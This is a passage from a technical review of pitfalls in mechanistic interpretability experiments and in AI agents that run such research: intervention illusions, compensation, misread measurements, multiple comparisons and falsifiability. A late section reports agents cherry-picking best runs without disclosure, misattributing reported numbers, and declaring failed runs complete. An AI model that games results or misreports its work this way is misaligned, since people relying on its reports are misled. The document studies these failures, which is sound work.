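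The result of a steering experiment also depends on the steering strength. *Mechanist* found an SAE feature in the genomics model Evo 2 that it linked to alpha helices, the coiled sections of proteins, and steered the model with it during DNA generation. At a strength of 8, the predicted helical content of the encoded proteins rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, compared with 43.2% when steering with a random feature. Greater strengths raised the helical content further, but far fewer of the sequences then contained a valid open reading frame, a stretch of DNA that can encode a protein. An agent that chose the strength by helical content alone would have picked one that damages the model's output.

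### States the model never reaches

An intervention is informative about a model's ordinary behaviour only if it leaves the model in a state that could ordinarily occur. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses simple geometry to show why interventions often fail to do this. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) into the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the model never naturally produces the two together.

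Grant and colleagues found that, in real models, altered states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ among themselves. This happened with all three methods they tested: patching along a difference of means, replacing a state with its SAE reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction, or a larger subspace, so that patching it produces the answer a hypothesis predicts.

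Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output does not change. Others activate pathways that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and these may happen to produce the answer the hypothesis predicted. Grant and colleagues call these departures pernicious, and stress that the harm depends on the claim. They cast doubt on the claim that the model normally uses a direction, but not on the claim that the direction can change the answer.

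In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions work for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP layer, u is a chosen direction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. They set b slightly above the highest value that u · x reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore stays at 0 on all of these prompts and becomes active only if an intervention pushes x past the natural limit. To label a successful intervention, they switched the planted pathways off. If the success disappeared, it had come from the wrong mechanism.

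Distrusting interventions that land far from the natural states proved an unreliable safeguard when Liu and Chen tested it on a task in which the model chooses between "he" and "she". They measured the probability that a distance ranks a success through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine one. Two distances that compare an altered state with the natural states nearest to it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking. A third, Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, reached 0.73 on GPT-2 Small but stayed below 0.4 in most tests on Qwen2.5-7B. Many of the misleading interventions landed close to natural states and caused problems only in later layers.

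Their own detector therefore examines the later layers. It restricts each neuron there to its range on ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

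Trained directions readily used the planted pathways. On the he-or-she task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on planted pathways of the easily visible kind. This shows how DAS behaves when such a pathway exists, but doesn't estimate how common they are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one demanding test on subject–verb agreement, where Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the main signal. The detector often misses unusual combinations, so the figures for the smaller models may be too low. The results still suggest that the danger is greatest when someone searches for a direction that works, and smaller when someone patches a whole component.

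### Other components make up the difference

Compensation causes the opposite error, in which a component that matters appears unimportant. The drop of only 5% after the removal of the name movers in GPT-2 Small is an example. An ablation measures the sum of two quantities:

measured change = direct effect of the removal + response of later components

If removing a head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and the backup heads then add back 1.8, the measured change is −0.2. An agent given only that measurement cannot distinguish this head from one that contributes 0.2 and has no backup. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that dormant backup behaviour also hides the role of components in larger language models.

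A researcher can separate the two quantities by removing the head while freezing every later component at its activation from the intact run. The output then changes by the direct effect, −2.0. When she lets the later components respond again, the change shrinks to −0.2, and the difference is the compensation. The frozen run is unnatural because the later heads behave as if the missing head were still there. It can show that a backup exists, but not what the model would do without the head.

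Removing several components together avoids the freezing. If removing either of two heads barely lowers performance but removing both lowers it by 2.0 points, each can compensate for the other. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so an agent needs some idea of which heads might compensate before it starts. The patching tool that Haklay and colleagues describe replaces the output of a single component, so their agent is poorly equipped to find such groups.

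### Dormant paths inside a component

An agent that has located a layer may next look for the exact direction within it that carries some piece of information. Patching a single direction changes only that part of the activation. If a is the activation from the source prompt, b is the activation in the run under study and v is a direction of length 1, then:

patched b = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Makelov and colleagues use a network with three hidden units to show how a causal experiment can mislead. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries the input to the output.

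Suppose we patch activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching the first unit does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching the second does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. But the runs differ by 4 on the first unit, and patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights the two units equally, adds 2 to each of them. This turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network gives for an input of 5. Neither unit influences the output on any real input, but an agent that saw this result would naturally conclude that the direction carries the input.

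The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues patched between Mary-and-John prompts that differed only in which name came first, and measured the percentage by which the logit difference fell. A fall of 100% means that the correct name's logit is, on average, no higher than the other name's. They studied the MLP layer in layer 8, which earlier researchers had not assigned a significant role in the circuit. Replacing the whole layer's activation gave −8%, meaning the logit difference rose slightly. Patching only a single direction that DAS found in the same layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%.

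To check the result, they split that direction into two parts. The first, which the layer's output weights map to zero, had no effect alone, and the second had an effect of 13.5%. Most of the 46.7% therefore came from using variation in the first part to change the second, which is normally almost constant. They also used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream, which had an effect of 140.7%. The effect was still 127.5% after they removed the part that the weights map to zero, and they accept this direction as genuine.

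Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that good directions also fail the check. In the small network, the third unit plainly carries the input. But when they removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output and patched with the remainder, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction would count as an illusion under the check.

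That result depends on how the remainder is scaled. The remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length less than 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is again 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The third unit then passes the check, but so does the misleading direction, because its remainder points the same way. The small network is too simple for the check to separate good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues called the network's distinctions artificial, since rotating the hidden units would exchange their roles.

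Wu and colleagues also object to the size of the effect in GPT-2 Small. The direction in the MLP layer changed which name the model preferred on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can reflect a very small change. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. This is a fair warning about near ties, but GPT-2 Small's logit difference on the task averages about 3.5, so the measured fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 points. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects of this size would reliably change the answer.

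The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction will probably fit only those facts, and that it may only insert the answer from its training pair.

The two groups also disagree about what a successful patch is evidence for. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about latent structure in the network. That is reasonable if the claim is that the direction can change which name the model prefers. An agent would more likely report that the MLP layer sends the name movers information about which name came first, and the −8% for the whole layer counts against that.

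Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison with the whole into a general check. They prove that the effects of patching a state's perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have opposing effects. In the small network, replacing the first two units together doesn't change the output, but patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises it by 4 and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. An experimenter who patches only one of these directions sees an effect that replacing both units doesn't produce.

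Trained directions tend to have such excess effects because their training rewards large effects. In one test on film reviews with a small Qwen model, a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training goal, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of replacing the entire input instead of to produce the largest possible effect. Across fourteen models, this brought the effects close to that of replacing the entire input, which shows that most of the excess had come from the training goal and not from the network.

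An agent that tries many directions and keeps the one with the largest effect does a similar search, so it probably runs a similar risk. Patching the whole state at the same place is a simple safeguard, because it shows how much of an effect the network itself produces there. It doesn't settle what a direction means, and the rule that effects add up need not hold for SAE features, which are not perpendicular to one another.

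### A necessary component with the wrong description

An intervention can avoid all of these problems and still support a false explanation, because showing that a model depends on a component does not show what the component computes. In the Mary-and-John circuit, previous token heads only pass each position information about the token before it. An agent that removes one and sees the logit difference fall could correctly conclude that the model needs the head, but wrongly label it a "recipient head".

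*Mechanist*'s study of belief shows how hard this is to rule out. It used 227 facts, each paired with a false alternative. A typical prompt begins "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles", although the final is in New Jersey. To test attributed belief, the prompt continues "James thinks the final is held in", and the right answer is Los Angeles. To test what the study calls personal belief, it continues "In reality, the final is held in", and the right answer is New Jersey. The model passes if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the other answer.

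*Mechanist* mainly studied Pythia-1B, an open model with 128 attention heads. It ranked the heads by how sensitive the right answer's score was to small changes in their parameters, and left out heads that mattered strongly for plain factual questions. It then set the leading candidates to zero. Zeroing head L4.H1 (head 1 in layer 4, counting from 0) cut attributed-belief accuracy from 0.86 to 0.34, but personal-belief accuracy only from 0.78 to 0.71. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only slightly, from 7.96 to 8.05. Zeroing three other heads together cut personal-belief accuracy from 0.78 to 0.21, while attributed-belief accuracy rose to 1.00 and perplexity to 8.23. *Mechanist* concluded that the model has separate heads for the two kinds of belief.

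For each result, it also removed 20 random sets of the same number of heads and 20 random sets of the same number of parameters. A result counted as localised only if it included a drop of at least 0.30 that was clearly larger than the drops from removing random heads, with little harm to the other tasks or to perplexity. Random removals changed little, which rules out the possibility that any damage of this size would ruin the tasks. The perplexity figures rule out a general loss of language ability.

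The controls provide much less evidence about the heads' role. *Mechanist* chose these heads because the right answer's score was sensitive to them, so removing them should do more damage than removing random heads, whatever they compute. It also chose and tested them on the same 227 facts, which may exaggerate the effects somewhat. A more demanding control would remove heads that matter as much for some other kind of copying or recall.

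Both tasks offer the model the same two answers and only swap which one is right. The accuracies can therefore be rewritten as the share of prompts on which Pythia-1B prefers the answer stated in the text, here Los Angeles:

| Heads set to zero | Asked what James thinks | Asked about reality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 22% | 64 points |
| L4.H1 | 34% | 29% | 5 points |
| The three personal-belief heads | 100% | 79% | 21 points |

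Without the three personal-belief heads, the model favours the stated answer much more often on both questions. This result is consistent with the heads handling beliefs, since *Mechanist* proposed that the two belief processes compete. It is equally consistent with the heads favouring remembered facts over whatever the text claims and having nothing to do with belief.

L4.H1 is different because, without it, the model gives the stated answer about equally often on both questions. Removing a head that copied stated answers in general would have made that answer less common on both, but removing L4.H1 made it slightly more common on the question about reality. L4.H1 could instead pass on the cue that separates "James thinks" from "In reality". Or it could respond to repetition, since only the attributed-belief prompt uses the name "James" twice, and help later heads repeat what followed the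 name the first time.

Results from other models make these simpler accounts more plausible. In two small Qwen models, *Mechanist* placed the attributed-belief head in layer 0. A head in that layer can read only individual words and their positions, because no earlier layer has combined them. The head may be essential for reporting what James thinks, but it can hardly hold a worked-out representation of his belief.

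The study also amplified the belief heads on facts not used to select them, and Pythia-1B's accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points. This shows that the heads' influence extends to new facts. But the scoring again compared a remembered answer with a stated one, so the result doesn't distinguish between the rival accounts.

Zero ablation is another reason for doubt, because later layers may depend on a constant part of these heads' output, which zeroing also removes. Replacing the output with mean or resampled activations instead of zeros would test this. Causal scrubbing is a stricter procedure that applies resampling systematically to a whole explanation.

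An agent could test the three personal-belief heads on prompts without a believer, such as "A poster gives the venue as Los Angeles. In reality, the final is held in". If the heads deal specifically with beliefs, removing them should have little effect on these prompts. If they promote remembered facts over the text, accuracy should collapse as it did before.

Testing L4.H1 requires prompts in which both possible answers come from the text. Suppose the text says that James believes the final is in Boston and Mary believes it is in Los Angeles. The clean prompt ends with "James thinks the final is held in", the counterfactual prompt ends with "Mary thinks the final is held in", and the agent measures the score for Boston minus the score for Los Angeles. It then places L4.H1's clean activation in the counterfactual run. If the head only signals that the answer should come from the text, its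 signal is the same in both prompts and the normalised effect should be near 0. If the head carries information about whose belief the prompt asks about, the effect should be well above 0.

A head that matches repeated names would also produce a positive effect, so the agent should run the test again with "He thinks" and "She thinks" in place of the names. Any effect that remains cannot come from a repeated name. The test is meaningful only on prompts that the intact model answers correctly, and a model as small as Pythia-1B may fail many of them. The agent should also patch in both directions, because an effect near 0 in one direction could mean that another head performs the same function as L4.H1.

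## How agents misread results and stop too soon

Even after a careful test of L4.H1, the agent would still have to decide whether the result supports its hypothesis, and whether to run another experiment or report a conclusion. Agents make mistakes in both decisions, sometimes even when the measurement is correct.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) studied these decisions in ten agent configurations, each a language model paired with the software that runs it. The agents investigated Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, using sparse autoencoders that each split one layer's activations into 131,072 features. In each of 20 tasks, the agent received a concept, such as cats or Portuguese text, and had to submit the one feature that best represented it. The tasks covered 17 concepts, three of them at two layers. Every agent attempted every task three times, for 600 investigations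 in total.

The agents could study the model only through a tool that took up to 64 texts at a time and returned either the features most active on those texts or the activations of particular candidate features. A good search therefore depended on writing texts that contained the concept and similar texts that didn't, such as a Portuguese paragraph and its Spanish translation.

### Three scores for one feature

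Tan and colleagues used three scores to compare each submitted feature with an "expert" feature for the same concept. People had chosen the expert features using Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features.

The rank score measures how prominent a feature is on texts that contain the concept. If r is the feature's average position when all 131,072 features are sorted by activation, then:

rank = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r(submitted) + r(expert))

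A feature as prominent as the expert feature scores 100, and a more prominent one can score up to 200.

Selectivity measures how well a feature separates texts with the concept from control texts. It uses the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept activates the feature more than a random control does, with ties counting as half:

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a selectivity of 0. Perfect separation gives 100.

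For the steering score, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appeared in Gemma's answers to 20 unrelated instructions. If T is the average rating:

steering = 100 × max(0, (T(steered) − max(T(unsteered), T(random direction))) / 4)

Kimi K3 scored highest of the agents on selectivity, at 92.91, close to the expert features' 98.92. Grok 4.6 was the best agent on steering, but its score of 31.47 was far below the expert features' 57.75. Kimi K3 also had the highest average across the three scores, 65.82, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were less than a point behind, too close to rank the three reliably.

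The steering gap mainly shows that a feature can identify a concept accurately and still have little influence on what the model writes. It does not establish that the agents judged causal evidence poorly, because their tool returned only activations and they could not steer with a candidate before submitting it. The agents' choices were also unstable. Depending on the agent, all three attempts ended in the same feature on only 20% to 55% of the tasks.

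### Correct measurements, wrong verdicts

The clearest misreading came from Claude Opus 5 on the Portuguese task. It wrote a Portuguese paragraph about a trip to a bakery and translated it into Spanish and English, which is a good test because only the language changes. The feature it later submitted had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. The feature therefore responded more to English than to Portuguese in the agent's own test, and steering with it produced no Portuguese.

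GLM-5.2 made a less obvious mistake when it looked for a feature for clinical symptoms. It correctly rejected a candidate that was active on any medical text, another that didn't activate on a sore throat, and a third that responded more to a customer's complaint about a damaged product than to real symptoms. It also wrote a patient history with no symptoms, about a 55-year-old accountant with no allergies whose father had died of a heart attack. The feature it chose had an activation of 70.25 on this text, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report.

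A response to a control text does not by itself rule out a feature, because the feature may respond much more strongly to the concept. The expert features were active on 61% of the closely related control texts and still separated them almost perfectly from texts about the concept. GLM-5.2 needed to compare the activation of 70.25 with the activations on real symptoms. Steering later also gave reason to doubt the feature, because Gemma introduced itself as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes. The feature may therefore represent the format of a patient record.

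*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar dismissal outside interpretability. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro concluded that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on its synthetic data, although it had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data. It called it plausible that its data was harder than real data, but then dismissed this explanation for irrelevant reasons. Prompting the agent to list alternative explanations would not have helped, because it had already listed the right one.

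Claude Opus 5 did much better on the cat task. One candidate feature activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat, slightly above the expert feature's 30.96. Opus 5 then tested both features on "Copycat killer", where the candidate activated at 44.00 and the expert feature at 1.27, and on "Catalytic converter", where the candidate activated at 24.54 and the expert feature at 0. It rejected the candidate and submitted the expert feature.

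Tan and colleagues' own records give reason to doubt their conclusion that the rejected feature merely detects the letters "cat". On the Portuguese task, Kimi K3 rejected a feature with the same number in the same layer because it had an activation of 35.33 on an English paragraph about a market and 39.75 on the Spanish translation. Neither paragraph contains those letters. If this is the same feature, it responds to much more than "cat". Opus 5 was right to reject the feature, because its texts showed that the feature does not represent cats, but they could not show what it does represent.

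An agent can also handle evidence well at one step and badly at the next. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), agents looked for a measurement that could identify particles. One agent rejected a false claim that the experimenters had planted in its instructions, but then defended its choice of measurement with three claims that its own tables contradicted. Four of the 15 agents outside the control group used physical arguments that conflicted with their data to defend a measurement.

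### Whether the expert features are a fair yardstick

The expert features are not ground truth, because nobody built a Portuguese feature into Gemma. For most tasks, the curators found candidates with 12 texts and checked them on another 20. The benchmark then used those same 20 texts to score both the expert features and the agents, which had never seen the texts. The expert features' selectivity of 98.92 is therefore partly a result of how they were chosen, and their six-point lead over the best agent might well shrink on new texts.

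The agents' own tests support this suspicion. The expert feature had an activation of 33.67 on an English paragraph that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about the Portuguese language, compared with 20.96 on a paragraph in Portuguese. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the same feature responded more than four times as strongly to a French paragraph about Brazil as to a Portuguese one. The feature may partly represent Portuguese as a topic.

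Sol chose a feature that was silent on the English paragraph and steered Gemma into Portuguese slightly better than the expert feature did, with a score of 88.75 against 85.00. It also had perfect selectivity. But its activations were weak, so its average position was 642.6, compared with 13.0 for the expert feature:

rank = 100 × (2 × 13.0) / (642.6 + 13.0) = 3.97

This reduced Sol's overall score on the task to 64, compared with 95 for the expert feature. The low rank means that many other features are more active on Portuguese text, but it hardly makes Sol's conclusion wrong.

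The steering comparison has a different problem, because Tan and colleagues tuned the steering strength for every alternative on five prompts but kept it fixed for each expert feature. On real estate listings, the expert feature scored only 39.4, while two features chosen by agents scored 90.0 and 94.4. But those two features also made Gemma's output incoherent or badly repetitive in 32.5% and 52.5% of cases, which the steering score doesn't measure.

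An expert feature is stronger evidence that a good answer was available than that a different answer is wrong. Opus 5's Portuguese feature can be judged wrong without comparing it to the expert feature, because it responded more strongly to English and steering with it failed.

### Where HyVE's loop breaks down

SAEScientist-Bench agents could not intervene on the model, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how agents design and run causal tests. HyVE, which explains circuit components one at a time, designs and runs such tests. Khan and colleagues examined each stage on 17 components.

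Initial hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 2 for how well they followed from the agent's observations. The models' plans for testing those hypotheses scored lower, from 1.24 for Claude to 1.71 for GPT-5.4.

The difference is probably smaller than it looks from these averages. A single author rated the hypotheses, whereas two people rated the plans and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. The two often disagreed, so this lowered the plans' averages. A hypothesis can also follow from the observations and still be false.

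In one example, however, an incomplete plan would have missed an error. In the transformer that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, one attention head attends evenly to all the tokens so far and averages a signal over them. HyVE wrongly described the head as attending mainly to "x" tokens. It planned to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the fraction changed. The fraction would change under either description, so this ablation could not have exposed the mistake, but inspecting the attention weights would have.

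GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code executions failed, compared with 7% for Claude. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misuse of the software library, and forgetting that an extra marker at the start of each sequence shifts every position by one. If a position error doesn't crash the code, the agent gets no warning and may patch the wrong word, then interpret the result as evidence about the right one.

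HyVE instructs the agent to choose "refuted" when a result is ambiguous. This guards against false support, but a failed experiment can then count against a true hypothesis. GPT-5.4 made better plans than Claude or Gemini, but it left more components unresolved after three attempts because so many of its tests failed to run.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta. Claude proposed that one head was the main route by which the third number reaches the answer. Removing the head had no effect, so Claude rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two stronger heads. Accuracy fell further than when only the two stronger heads were removed.

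Gemini mistook correlation for causation on the same circuit. The logit lens finds a strong signal of the answer in several late components, but removing any one of them barely affects accuracy. Gemini often described components with such signals as causes of the answer, and most of its descriptions were wrong.

### Stopping with an alternative untested

HyVE stops as soon as a hypothesis passes. The agents in SAEScientist-Bench decided when to stop, with a limit of 60 minutes per task but no limit on steps. Their habits differed widely, as the averages for five of them show.

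| Agent | Candidates tested | Different texts written | Searched again after testing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | 38.9 | 16.7% | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 61.7% | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.6 | 51.2 | 36.7% | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 83.4 | 88.3% | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.2 | 115.1 | 65.0% | 57.3 |

More work did not reliably produce a better score. Kimi K3 seldom went back to look for new candidates and still came first, so a short investigation has not necessarily ended too soon. Whether the agent stopped with a promising alternative untested is more informative than how long it worked.

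In 21 of its 60 investigations, Claude Sonnet 5 had the expert feature in its search results but submitted a different feature without testing the expert one directly. Claude Opus 5 did this only five times. However, Opus 5 tested the expert feature and then chose a different feature 27 times, compared with nine times for Sonnet 5. The two submitted the expert feature almost equally often, 25 and 24 times. Opus 5's extra tests brought little benefit because it often rejected the expert feature after measuring it, though some of those decisions may have been reasonable.

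Testing one more text can sometimes change the conclusion. In one set of runs on the Portuguese task, Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna all submitted a feature that fails to steer. That feature's activation is 33.83 on a Portuguese paragraph about Sunday mornings, but 0 on a Portuguese request for a restaurant table. Sol measured activations on both texts and chose a different feature. The feature it submitted was not in the top 80 on any of its first eight texts, and Sol found it only after widening its search to the top 500.

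### The best of 80 candidates

A longer search has its own danger. As with HyVE's repeated attempts, the chance of a false pass grows with each candidate, and Opus 5 tested about 80 per task. Suppose that all 80 were worthless, that each had a 5% chance of passing a check by luck, and that the results were independent. Then:

expected false passes = 80 × 0.05 = 4

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.95⁸⁰ = 0.98

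Suppose an agent tests 80 features that have no real effect, using a test with a 5% false positive rate. On average, four will pass by chance. If the agent reports only the best-scoring feature, the result will look convincing to anyone who doesn't know about the other 79. Related features tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one false pass but leaves the expected number at four.

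Counting only the 80 candidates can also understate the problem, because the agent's tool had already picked them from 131,072 features for being active on the agent's texts. Even if no feature in the dictionary were related to the concept, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass about 6,550 of them. When an agent tests candidates on the same texts it used to find them, they can pass partly because of the same chance patterns that got them selected.

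The simplest fix is again to test only the finalist on fresh texts. A worthless finalist then has only a 5% chance of passing, however many candidates the agent tried earlier. If the agent instead retests all four candidates that passed by chance and accepts any that passes again, the chance of a false pass rises to 19%.

Another repair is to make the test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests:

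0.05 / 80 = 0.000625

If each candidate has to meet this threshold, the chance of any false pass among the 80 is at most 5%, but the agent needs more data. Suppose it compares three Portuguese texts with three controls. The best possible result is that all three Portuguese texts activate the feature more than every control, and a feature unrelated to Portuguese would do this by chance one time in 20. Six texts of each kind are still too few, since the chance is then one in 924. With seven of each it is one in 3,432, which meets the threshold.

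A test set stops being fresh once the agent has seen the results and revised its choice. In its plan for a project on training algorithms, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) keeps the final test conditions and results sealed until the candidate is frozen, and counts failed runs towards the result. This matters because a promise to fix the analysis in advance is hard to enforce. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run a released language model immediately and as often as she likes, so she can see the results before she registers a plan. An agent with the target model loaded can do the same, which is a good reason to let separate software hold the test texts.

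Agents can still benefit from choosing among attempts. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, choosing the attempt with the best development score out of eight raised the score on hidden tests by 6.4 points over a random attempt. This was about half the gain from always choosing the attempt that would do best on those tests. But an agent that reported the winning development score as its result would probably overstate its performance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured such overstatement by testing coding agents' work on data from a later year than the one the agents had used for tuning.

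### Missing attempts and claims of success

The Bonferroni correction requires an accurate count of attempts, which agents don't always report. Most of the evidence for this comes from machine-learning research more broadly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists selecting results after the fact as one of four risks in systems that automate the whole research process. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a case study called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this briefly or not at all. The agents' transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained after removing the selection that went beyond what the task's rules allowed.

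Alfaqeeh and colleagues also studied errors in the numbers that agents report. In a benchmark of 135 papers written by agents, only 21 passed an LLM judge's integrity check, although a different judge passed twice as many on a sample of 30. People then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. An agent doing interpretability research would make the same kind of error if it reported the effect of patching one head as the effect of patching another. A reader who only searched the files for the number would find it and might assume it was correct.

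Misread results can also shape the rest of an investigation. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments in which agents tried to train a small language model faster. Of the results that agents interpreted as improvements, only 16% beat the best result so far, yet 91% became the basis for later experiments. In 150 chip design experiments, 29% of the results that agents interpreted as improvements were real improvements, but so were 20% of those they interpreted as no improvement. The agents' verdicts on chip design therefore provided little information about which experiments had worked.

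The agent's final message is no more dependable. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a test of ten language models in Claude Code in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a statement that the work was complete. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) lists declaring success "despite obvious failures" as a recurring problem in four attempts to produce research papers automatically.

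Agents sometimes do correct their claims when results go against them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined agents' code and transcripts from two projects. The agents began with more marketable claims and gave them up as negative results came in, although seven of 11 people surveyed had expected the agent to manipulate or cherry-pick its results. Subagents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught all five before the final draft. That agent had explicit instructions to double-check its subagents' work, so a pipeline without such a check may catch fewer errors.

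## Tests that could prove an explanation wrong

An agent can report every number accurately and still learn little if none of its experiments could have contradicted its explanation. An explanation is falsifiable when it rules out some result that an experiment could produce, the agent writes that result down before running the experiment, and the experiment would probably produce that result if the explanation were false.

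Explanations in ordinary words often rule out very little. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. If a neuron labeled "mentions of pizza and related food items" didn't activate on "mozzarella", a defender of the label could answer that cheese isn't related closely enough. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't specify whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as program code. An easier remedy is for the agent to list some texts on which the component must be active and some on which it must be inactive.

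The third condition depends on the test's false-pass rate. Suppose half of an agent's hypotheses are true, true hypotheses pass a test 95% of the time, and false ones pass with probability f. Then:

share of passing hypotheses that are true = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × f)

If f is 0.8, the share is 54%, barely above the 50% the agent started with. If f is 0.1, the share is 90%. Removing a component and looking for a drop in performance is often close to the 0.8 case, because many explanations of the component predict a drop.

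### Held-out texts and hard negatives

The simplest test of a claim about what activates a feature uses held-out texts, which played no part in forming the claim. Some contain the concept. Others are hard negatives, which resemble those texts but lack the concept. Suppose an agent proposes that an SAE feature is active on apologies. It writes 100 apologies and 100 sentences that only look like apologies, such as "The garden was in a sorry state", and predicts that only the apologies will activate the feature. In fact, 90 of the apologies and 40 of the hard negatives activate it:

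recall = 90 / 100 = 0.90

precision = 90 / (90 + 40) = 0.69

Recall is the share of apologies that activate the feature, and precision is the share of activating texts that are apologies. The claim is wrong as it stands, because 31% of the activating texts are not apologies. If the 40 non-apologies that activate the feature all contain the word "sorry" and the 60 that don't activate it lack the word, the feature may respond to the word itself, and that explanation can be tested next.

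Easy negatives would have hidden the problem. If the agent had used 100 random sentences as negatives and only one had activated the feature, precision would have been 90/91, or 0.99. Precision also depends on the ratio of positive to negative texts. With 1,000 hard negatives and the same 40% activation rate, it falls to 90/490, or 0.18, so a report should also give the activation rate for each kind of text.

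Small test sets give imprecise estimates of how often hard negatives activate a feature. If 40 of 100 do, the true rate probably lies between 31% and 50%. InterpAgent writes only 12 controls per hypothesis, and if five of them activate the feature, the true rate could easily be between 19% and 68%. The agent also has to decide beforehand what counts as active, because a feature can respond weakly to hard negatives and still separate them well from positive examples, as the expert features in SAEScientist-Bench did.

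Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test on 300 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases the label covers and put each into a sentence. Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and judged more than 95% valid. To find activations the label misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covers it.

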